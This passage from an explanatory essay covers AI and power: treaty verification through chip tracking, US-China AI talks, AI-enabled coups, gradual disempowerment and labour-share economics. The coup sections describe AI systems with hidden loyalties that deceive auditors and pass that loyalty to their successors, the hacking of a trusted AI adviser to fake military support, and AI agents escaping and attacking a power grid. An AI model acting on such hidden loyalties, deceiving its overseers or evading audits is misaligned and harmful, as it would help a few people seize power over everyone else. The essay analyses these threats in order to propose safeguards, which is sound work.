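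Belfield's proposal covers benefits more fully than the others do. His agency would promote safety, access to AI and the sharing of its benefits, and he hopes that the gains would be "broadly shared around the world". In the meantime, allies would get chips and a place in the project. Helping to run the data centres would also give partners more security than a promise would, though the host government could still seize the machines.

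Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's final phase, so China would be brought in last. Beijing would see a large alliance building superintelligence without China as the same threat it already faces, but moving faster. The plan could therefore make sharing more reliable among members while giving China, the main outsider, a stronger reason to sabotage the project.

### What inspectors could check

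All these agreements need some way to detect cheating. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide, while the sensitive goods under nuclear export controls each have 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Scher and colleagues propose first finding existing chips through sales records, electricity consumption, spies and whistleblowers, then tracking every new chip from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 16 chips would need around two years to reach the treaty's upper limit. Inspectors would begin by visiting monitored sites in person, and tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the monitoring. Belfield describes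 a method that reveals less to inspectors, who send a mathematical puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. If the answer comes late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run.

MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take only 10²⁴ in about two years, which is within the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research, but research is harder to track than hardware because a government could hide a small team of mathematicians much more easily than a data centre. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and informants.

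Rival states can count chips to check that nobody is about to win, but they can't check in the same way that a winner would share. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that advanced AI will help states make binding commitments and check one another without exposing their secrets. Those tools may arrive too late, because by the time AI can enforce a treaty between great powers, one of the parties may have a good idea who is going to win.

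### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The two countries discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Days later, after Xi Jinping visited the White House, the US administration announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a separate communication channel for serious incidents.

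Nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China AI communication channel or what each side would have to disclose, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House gave no date for the channel to start operating, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

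Before Trump and Xi held their next summit, in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about their differences. After the summit, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that a human must always be involved in launching a major military operation.

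No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA. Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry said only that the countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, without mentioning limits on military systems. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more operations, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

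On November 20 Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology "may be too super". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change of tone, as he had previously insisted that regulation would help China. Yet during the same trip he rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

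So far the United States and China have committed to more talks and to an alert channel whose scope is unclear, but neither has promised to slow down. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent says American developers must keep their lead because this is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

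The alert channel could still prevent a war. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick and believable warning might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. The channel would help with misjudgment, one of Fearon's causes of war, but it would not reassure a country that correctly understood its rival's intentions and feared what the rival would be able to do next year.

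The announced terms don't cover sharing the gains either. Benefits are among the dialogue's topics, but neither side has offered the other a share of income from superintelligence or a say in its use. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in December, when the United States hosts the G20 group of large economies in Miami.

### The middle powers' call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, on September 21. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

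The leaders want developers to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask United Nations members to explore a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI reaches certain levels of capability. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

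None of this is binding. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls it "just a call to action", though perhaps a promising sign that middle powers are learning to coordinate. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. That probably made it easier to sign. Stubb hopes that the United States and China will eventually join.

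The statement comes closer to addressing sharing than anything Trump and Xi have announced. Its signatories want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trustworthy ways of evaluating AI, so that the gap in countries' ability to benefit doesn't widen. Such expertise would help a government choose and use AI safely, but it wouldn't entitle the country to any of the income or give it a vote on what the leading developers build.

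The signatories have some leverage because they include the Netherlands (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). They could make access to ASML's machines conditional on a share of the gains. Instead they have made an appeal, which requires little of them and gives Washington and Beijing no reason to answer.

Britain stayed out of the statement, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that his country would lead work on a global AI agreement. Britain will chair the G20 next year. On November 12, British and Norwegian ministers signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Cabinet Office. It covers computing, defence and safety testing, and commits them to "explore collaboration".

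## How could a small group rule without other people's cooperation?

Agreements between countries don't settle who will rule inside each one. If the United States or China gains a lasting advantage through AI, the benefits could go to its whole population or only to whoever has seized the government. So far, though, even a dictator has needed soldiers to enforce his orders, officials to administer them and workers to keep the economy going, and all of these people can refuse.

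Some South Korean commanders refused to cooperate in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers voted within hours to lift it. The commanders' refusal probably prevented something much worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026). People can also withhold cooperation after a takeover succeeds. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because of widespread discontent.

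### Why soldiers join coups they dislike

Soldiers don't always refuse, even when most of them prefer the existing government. *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. It treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that officers on the ground can't easily tell whether a coup will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

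Suppose an officer prefers the government to the plotters of a coup. Siding with the government is worth 10 to him if it survives, siding with the plotters is worth 6 if they win, and backing the loser is worth −20. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, staying loyal is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p and joining is worth 6p − 20(1 − p), so he joins once p is above about 0.54. If every officer reasons this way, a coup that none of them wants can succeed because each expects the others to join.

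Coup plotters try to make victory look certain. They capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and occupy important buildings so the claim seems true. Sometimes they call the senior commanders together, tell them that everyone in the room has already agreed, and wait to see if anyone objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of the army might be enough for a coup if the rest can't find out what their colleagues really think.

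Singh finds that a coup's success correlates strongly with the plotters' ability to appear in control. The strategic analyst Mitchell Sutton rates the data highly but notes that the case studies rest mainly on research in Ghana. Military coups are very rare in established democracies, where soldiers expect one another to obey the law. That expectation may disappear if machines replace the soldiers.

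### AI systems that obey one leader

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes state power by relying on AI systems instead of the people earlier plotters needed. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this might happen in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. No existing system can do all of this.

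The most straightforward route suits a head of state. The armed forces replace soldiers with autonomous weapons, perhaps during a confrontation with a rival power that leaves little time for scrutiny. As commander-in-chief, the president insists that the machines obey him. Their designers train them to follow both the law and the president, without deciding which takes priority. This gives him a force that will carry out at least some illegal orders, so he can start to ignore the courts and the legislature. Davidson expects such a president to use no more violence than he needs. Protesters would go home when the drones arrived, and AI systems would replace officials who refused to cooperate.

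A general could use the same route if the military's top commanders controlled the weapons. Neither the general nor the president would need to hide much. Davidson thinks current US law might allow robots that simply obey the president, though he believes they would violate the intention of the Constitution. He considers China and Russia at very high risk because their leaders already face few restraints.

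Obedient AI in ministries would also help a leader who removes checks on his power gradually, as happened in Venezuela. Governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use. With enough AI, a president could monitor everyone and prosecute only his opponents, with no civil servants to delay his orders or leak them to journalists.

### Hidden loyalties

The head of an AI company has no official authority to command an army, so he would have to prepare a coup in secret. He could use AI systems with a hidden loyalty, which appear to serve the institution that uses them while working for somebody else. The danger grows once AI does most of a developer's research, because few employees will be able to notice that something is wrong. A compromised system could help build its successors and pass its loyalty on to them. If the armed forces later bought weapons that these systems had designed,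 the company's leader could order a coup without anyone in the chain of command knowing that he had the means. A senior official or a foreign government might attempt the same, but Forethought considers company leaders the greatest risk.

Researchers have already built test models that hide a goal until they can act on it. These models' deception is basic and easy to discover, and hiding a loyalty in a widely used model would currently be very difficult. Nobody knows whether such loyalties will become easier to hide or easier to find as AI improves. Davidson told AXRP that a company leader would also have to worry that someone might examine a stored copy of the model five years later with better tests.

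Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has staged a coup with its own weapons. He suggests this is because manufacturers needed soldiers to use the weapons, and because several competing companies would have had to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if one developer's AI designed all the weapons, no other company would have to join the plot.

### Exclusive access to the best AI

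Both of these routes require a government to rely heavily on AI. A small group might not need this if it had far more capable AI than anyone else. Company executives are the most likely to have such an advantage, because a developer uses its models internally before releasing them and may never release the most dangerous ones. Heads of state and senior officers could demand access on grounds of national security, especially if the government had merged the leading developers into a single project.

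Military officers might use such access to deceive their own colleagues. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a few officers with clearance to use the best hacking tools break into an AI adviser that most of the army consults. They use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad military support. This works like capturing a radio station, except that each soldier hears the announcement from an adviser he trusts.

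A president could ask the best AI how to win elections by a landslide, which legal loopholes to exploit, or how to get obedient systems into the army. He could also hack autonomous weapons that the armed forces already use, turning some off and taking control of the rest.

A company leader might build his own weapons. In one scenario, a company automates its research, replaces its staff and earns enough to build factories and robots on a huge scale. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of small drones and uses them to seize the capital. This depends on bold assumptions about what AI can invent and how quickly factories can produce it. But the chief executive might not need to defeat the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

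### How long the lead would have to last

A small group loses its exclusive access when others get equally good AI. Downloadable open-weight models limit how long that takes. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, they have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking ability, which matters more for a coup. These figures may be too low, since *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

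Epoch's estimate also compares models that are available to customers. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a four-month lag becomes seven months for anyone relying on open models. The gap would widen further if AI sped up the leader's research fivefold while others continued at today's pace. In seven months, the leader would then make as much progress as now takes almost three years.

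How long a lead the plotters would need depends on the plot. Hacking an AI adviser and announcing a coup might take days once everything was ready, so a lead of four months would be ample. Winning a series of elections would take years, which would give opponents time to get similar advice. Building weapons in secret falls in between, and the plotters could stay ahead even after rivals caught up in AI, because the rivals would still have to build their own weapons. An open model also does little for people who lack the computers to run many copies of it.

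A president who openly puts obedient robots into the army does not need better AI than his opponents, because they have no authority to install theirs in the government's weapons. Open models therefore offer more protection against plots by companies than against a head of state.

### Whether the plotters could trust one another

A group that seized power would face the same danger as the ruling coalitions described earlier, whose stronger members expel the weaker ones when it is safe to do so. A president and a company chief might plan a coup together, with the president contributing legal authority and the chief contributing AI. Once they had won, the one the AI obeyed could get rid of the other. Forethought expects that a coup leader could replace even his closest allies with AI.

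Sensible accomplices would foresee betrayal and might refuse to take part, or insist that the AI systems act only on joint orders. That would protect them until one of them found a way to retrain the systems. The fear of betrayal should therefore discourage plots that need several people, such as an engineer, a general and a minister, but it would not stop a single leader whose AI workforce can do all their jobs.

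A leader who relied on AI instead of people would still have to trust the AI. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, argued that a company leader who had created a secretly loyal system ought to worry that it was secretly disloyal to him. Filan thought even a one in twenty chance of handing the world to a misaligned AI might put off someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson wasn't convinced, because the leader could have much better tests than outsiders and might already have accepted a similar risk by releasing the model. But he agreed that a leader planning to seize power would want to get his AI into the army faster than his competitors, and that worry about misalignment would make him hesitate.

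### How quickly armies and ministries would adopt it

Armed forces usually take years to buy and test new equipment, but the US military has reportedly used Claude in its raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help with targeting in Iran, according to Forethought. AI did not replace the soldiers in either case. Until machines can fight without soldiers, a president who wants to use force against his own country has to persuade people to do it.

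The delay also makes a company's plot harder. Davidson expects a future military to use hundreds of different AI systems across many kinds of equipment, with many of the systems designed for a single purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to keep control of them all while contractors and security officers, already looking for Chinese sabotage, checked the designs. He thinks this might be impossible.

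War could shorten the delay, since a country that feared defeat might accept weapons it hadn't tested properly. Partial automation might also be enough. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed if 10% of the military systems obeyed him and the other 90% were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

When asked, Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He imagined two uncertain steps, each with a probability of around 40%, which would give 16%, then wondered whether to go higher because either a company or a president might attempt a coup. He gives a similar figure for a takeover by AI itself. These are one researcher's judgements, and the 2025 paper gives no probability.

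### Could machines refuse unlawful orders?

If soldiers' refusals have protected democracies, developers could try to train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders too. Supporters call this law-following AI. Such a military robot would obey a lawful order to defend a bridge but refuse to arrest the legislature.

It is hard to say what such a system should do when the law is unclear. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may each claim that the other is acting illegally. If the machines deferred completely to a supreme court, its judges could use them to stage their own coup. Davidson suggests that AI could predict what the judges would decide if they acted reasonably and in good faith, but someone would have to train it to recognise good faith. A president could also use a capable AI adviser to invent legal arguments to persuade the machines.

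Some helpful acts are illegal, too. Filan pointed out that the United States exists because colonists broke British law, and that machines enforcing the law perfectly could keep a bad government in power. A law-following robot might also obey dangerous orders because they are legal. If the law allows a president to command robots personally, the robot will accept him as its commander.

Machines would also lack the variety of a human army. Soldiers differ in conscience and loyalty, so a plotter can't be sure how many will obey an order, whereas copies of one model will tend to make the same decision. If the training has worked, they will all refuse, which would protect the public better than human soldiers do. If it has failed, or if someone has altered the model, they may all obey.

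Governments may not want machines that can refuse orders. The Pentagon's worry that Anthropic might refuse one of its requests could apply equally to any weapon that can decide whether to follow its orders.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Forethought wants developers and governments to write rules against misuse into their contracts and into the documents that describe how AI models should behave. Under these rules, models would refuse to help with coups or hidden loyalties, and no individual would command enough autonomous weapons to seize power. The rules are hard to enforce because a coup can be made up of many innocent-looking steps, such as lobbying or searching for software flaws. Strict rules would also get in the way of ordinary work, which would give a leader an excuse to remove them.

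Independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties by examining a model's internal workings, training data and training code. Companies may refuse to give them this much access. Even with full access, auditors may fail if the developer has much better AI than they do, or if a secretly loyal system has learned to pass their tests. Davidson therefore suggests that developers deposit copies of their models somewhere safe, so that investigators can check them later with better methods. Someone would have to confirm that each deposited copy matched the model in use.

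Sharing the best AI with auditors, government safety institutes and legislators from every major party would reduce the danger from exclusive access, because they could see what the leaders could do and get equally good advice. Forethought favors making strategic advice widely available but restricting AI that can design weapons, because terrorists and hostile states might also get hold of it. More dangerous capabilities can safely be shared with fewer people, and are more useful to any of those people who want to seize power.

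Armed forces could also buy AI from several providers, so that one compromised company wouldn't control all their weapons. This doesn't help if every provider used the same developer's AI to design its products. It also doesn't help enough if the uncompromised systems don't intervene, since Davidson estimates that compromising 10% of the systems could then be sufficient. He proposes a stronger arrangement in which one company's AI controls a robot and another's can shut it down. A plotter would then have to compromise both, although the off-switch would also give an enemy something to attack.

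A leader strong enough to stage a coup might be strong enough to abolish these safeguards first. Forethought replies that some of them, such as contract terms, can't be changed without another party's consent. It also expects that many potential plotters would act only if power were easy to seize. Rival states might agree to share behind a veil of ignorance, when none knows which will come out ahead, and ambitious leaders might accept rules that protect them from one another for the same reason.

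The 2026 proposals focus on government, where Forethought thinks existing checks are weakest. Contracts often forbid companies to keep any data on how officials use their models, so the companies can't detect abuse. Autonomous weapons in the United States are subject only to a Defense Department directive, which the government could withdraw at any time. Forethought wants Congress to limit these weapons by law, require agencies to log their use of AI, and have automated systems report suspicious behaviour to courts or congressional committees. It also wants national security whistleblowers to be free to talk to Congress, and congressional auditors to have more staff and expertise to inspect secret projects.

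Logs are useful only if someone outside the executive branch can read them, and much military and intelligence work is secret. New rules could also slow the adoption of AI, which Forethought considers a real drawback if foreign rivals don't accept similar limits. It hopes to attach its proposals to the defence and intelligence bills that Congress must pass every year, and thinks a Congress controlled by the president's opponents, which the November elections have produced, would be more interested in oversight. Forethought also supports watchdog groups, secure communication for citizens and pledges by AI researchers to boycott certain uses. It concedes that tools for citizens might slow a gradual erosion of checks but wouldn't help against a sudden takeover with advanced weapons.

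## Why might firms and governments stop sharing once they need fewer workers?

Safeguards against coups would not protect people from losing income and political influence gradually, without anyone breaking the law. A company might replace its staff because its competitors have done so, and a government might spend less on schools because it no longer depends on educated workers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The term refers to people losing influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture.

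### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without people. A government that wants tax revenue and a capable army has a reason to educate children and keep them healthy, whether or not its leaders care about them. Every society so far has depended on its people in this way, so it is easy to overlook how much that dependence matters.

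AI that could do most jobs would weaken both kinds of influence. Strikes would achieve little, and people without wages would have less say over what companies produce. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms and states to replace people with AI. A firm that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster rivals, and a state that kept human officials and soldiers might fall behind other states. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and a minimum wage for human workers but not for AI. And if students stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, employers will find fewer qualified people and have another reason to automate.

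In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to buy necessities even though the economy is growing.

A government could tax the owners of AI and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who used to fund the state would then depend on it. Officials would have leverage over citizens instead of the other way round.

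The paper argues from incentives, and nobody has observed the whole process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. Years of falling employment might instead bring strikes, new governments or bans on some kinds of automation. But people would have to act while they still had leverage, and the early stages might look like ordinary prosperity.

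### Governments that live on AI profits

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a narrower argument about money in their essay series The Intelligence Curse. The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil gains little by making its citizens more productive, because it needs only enough roads and workers to get the oil to a port. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies to treat most people the same way once AI does the work.

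Suppose a government spends 150,000 dollars educating a child, who then pays 250,000 dollars more in tax over her life than she would have without schooling. The treasury gains 100,000 dollars. If AI drives down graduates' wages until schooling adds only 20,000 dollars in tax, the treasury loses 130,000 dollars. Voters may still want schools and get them, but the government no longer has a financial reason to fund them.

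In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine say we will know the intelligence curse is taking hold when rich countries' revenues start to look like those of resource states.

Drago and Laine argue that the need for customers may not stop companies from letting ordinary people become poor, because the owners of AI, land, power stations and robots could trade with one another. These owners might want military strength, a settlement on Mars or more security for themselves, none of which requires ordinary people to buy anything.

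### When revolt stops being a threat

People who add little to government revenue may still get a share if rulers fear them. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson made this fear central to their theory of how democracy begins, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*. Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides, lays out the model. A rich elite receives a share θ of national income and everyone else receives 1 − θ. Citizens can revolt, and a revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a share μ of the economy. The citizens keep the remaining 1 − μ, so they gain from revolting only if

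θ > μ.

Suppose national income is 100 a year, the elite's share is θ = 0.6, and a revolt would destroy a fraction μ = 0.4 of the economy. Citizens have 40 and would have 60 after a revolt, so the elite has to take the threat of revolt seriously. Now suppose AI raises the elite's share to θ = 0.9, and a revolt would destroy 95% of the economy, perhaps because the owners could disable the machines. Citizens now have only 10, but a revolt would leave them with 5, so they can no longer credibly threaten one even though inequality has risen.

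The threat of revolt disappears because μ, the share of income that a revolt would destroy, has risen. If μ had stayed at 0.4, greater inequality would have made revolt far more tempting, because revolting would have raised the citizens' income from 10 to 60. Nobody knows whether AI would raise or lower μ. Owners might be able to lock rebels out of their systems, which would raise it, but an automated factory might also survive a revolution better than one whose managers flee the country, which would lower it.

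Even a real threat may win citizens only a temporary concession, because they can't organise a revolt whenever they like and the elite can stop paying once the danger passes. In the first example, suppose citizens can revolt in half of all years, and taxes can transfer at most 24 a year to them. If the elite pays only in dangerous years, citizens average 52 a year, which is less than the 60 they would get by revolting. If they have the vote, they can collect 24 every year and have 64. The elite can prevent a revolt by extending the vote, because this makes its promise to share believable.

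The elite could also use force. Democracy would reduce its income from 60 to 36 every year, while repression would cost it money only in the dangerous years, so it would choose democracy only if repression cost more than 48 in each of those years. Automated surveillance and obedient drones could make repression much cheaper than that.

Greater inequality also makes repression more attractive to the elite, because a poorer majority would vote for higher taxes. In the model, democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality, because citizens don't threaten to revolt when inequality is low and the elite prefers repression when it is very high.

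History is broadly consistent with this theory, since most extensions of the vote in nineteenth-century Europe and twentieth-century Latin America came during social unrest. But Acemoglu says much remains to be done to test it, and other economists suggest that elites extended the vote to reduce costly patronage or because they profited from a better educated workforce. AI might remove the workforce motive too. The basic model also assumes that democracy is permanent once it exists, so it can't be used to predict whether citizens who already vote would lose their influence.

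### How far labour's share could fall

People's leverage also depends on how well machines can replace them. Economists have disagreed about this for two centuries. David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery was no danger to workers, but he had changed his mind by 1821 (Krugman 2026, *Technology, Capital and Skills*).

In the simplest case, AI and workers are perfect substitutes. If workers and AI each produce 1 unit of output, labour earns 50% of all income. If AI's output then grows to 99 while workers still produce 1, labour's share falls to 1%. Wages don't change, because each worker produces as much as before. But a general strike, which would once have halved output, would now reduce it by 1%.

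Machines and workers are usually less interchangeable than this. Economists measure how easily firms swap one for the other by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. Starting from equal shares, a 99-fold increase in machines changes the ratio of labour's income to capital's income from 1 to

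(1/99)^((σ − 1)/σ).

The table applies this formula, with the wage starting at 1 and total output at 2.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output | Labour's share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 99% | 3.9 |
| 1 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 9% | 5.5 |
| Infinite | 100 | 1% | 1 |

When σ is 0.5, the economy has far more machines than people to work with them, so workers take nearly all the income. When σ is 2, labour's share collapses but wages still rise more than fivefold, so a small share of income doesn't have to mean poverty.

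The evidence so far suggests that capital does not easily replace labour. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, despite huge growth in machinery. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that reached the same conclusion, at least for the United States. They expect labour's share to fall towards zero once robots and AI can do every job.

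In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) finds a large fall in labour's share of income plausible but thinks a fall to zero requires extreme assumptions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep growing faster than labour forever. Investors will keep adding machines only while the return covers the machines' loss of value and rewards people for saving. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year because better models replace it, and savers want a 3% return, another machine has to earn at least 33% a year, however many already exist. If the return drops below that, investors stop adding machines and labour keeps some share of income.

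But people could lose much of their leverage long before labour's share reached zero. If it fell from 60% to 20%, average wages would still rise if total output more than tripled, yet employers and governments would depend on workers much less. Rising wages therefore aren't a reliable sign of safety, and they may not last. In a simple projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages climb during the early stages of automation, then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

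### Who would own the machines

If work brought in little income, people's incomes would depend more on what they owned. Trammell and Patel revisit the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because extra capital has usually reduced returns and raised wages. They compare this to well owners in a desert who keep digging until water is so cheap that they earn less and everyone else gains. But robots that can do any job would stay useful as they multiplied, so their owners' incomes could keep growing.

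Income and wealth are already distributed unequally. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States, Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest income Gini on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth at all. For many others, the main asset is a modest house, which would do little to help produce computers or robots.

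Even two families who start with equal fortunes could end up with very unequal wealth. Suppose both earn a 20% return each year, but one reinvests everything and the other spends half its income. After 20 years, the first family is almost six times as rich as the second. If neither can earn a wage, the second has no obvious way to catch up.

Small investors may also miss the best investments. The share of US corporate capital held by private firms, which most people can't invest in, has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Small investors can own part of a private developer indirectly, as Microsoft's shareholders do through its stake in OpenAI, but Trammell and Patel think this makes up for only some of what they miss.

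The gap between countries could widen too. Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing equipment and giving underused workers more productive jobs. If robots can work anywhere, a large workforce would no longer attract investment. Oil and minerals might help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income.

Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel are too quick to conclude that labour would earn nothing if capital could replace it more easily. Their argument about ownership still partly holds, since shareholders would gain from any large fall in labour's share of income. But if workers kept 40% of income, people without shares would still have wages to save and invest.

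### What has happened to jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence that AI had displaced workers across the whole economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, they found that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones.

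The gap has widened since it was first reported in August 2025, and no comparable gap has appeared among experienced workers. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Interest rates also rose sharply that year, which makes it harder to tell how much AI contributed.

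Studies of unemployment have found smaller effects. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* describes earlier research that used five measures of exposure to AI. On three of them, more exposed workers had the same unemployment rate as other workers, and on the other two the rates differed by only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. That research predates the latest payroll figures and covered workers of all ages, so a problem confined to new entrants could easily have been averaged out.

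The payroll data fit the early part of the gradual disempowerment story, in which employers stop training people for work they expect AI to do. The data don't show that governments have begun to neglect citizens. A young customer service worker who can't find a job can still vote, and her parents are probably still employed.

### What oil states can tell us

Oil states are the closest historical comparison to a government funded by AI profits. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil governments use low taxes and generous spending to quiet demands for representation, that they can afford strong security forces, and that oil wealth doesn't bring the education and specialised jobs that help people organise. A government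 funded by AI profits might have all these advantages.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). A country may depend on oil because bad government has kept its other industries small, so comparing it with richer democracies can be misleading. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to produce dictatorship.

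Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies and started collecting most of the profits. If they are right, a government that taxed away most of the profits from AI would be more like an oil state than one that left them with private companies. Those companies, however, might then become powerful enough to ignore the government.

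Norway shows that resource wealth doesn't have to harm a population. Its oil fund is worth over 1.7 trillion dollars, more than 300,000 dollars per person, and its people are among the best off in the world. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. The Intelligence Curse cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. This is encouraging for rich democracies, where much of the AI industry is based, provided their institutions are sound when the wealth from AI arrives.

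Alaska has no personal income tax and pays residents an annual dividend from its oil fund. Residents value the dividend but don't fully control it. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half of it, and the state's supreme court let the cut stand. This happened even though residents could vote against him and many of them had jobs.

Dictatorships with similar oil wealth have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt led Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. This fits Acemoglu's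 model, in which rulers make concessions to people they fear.

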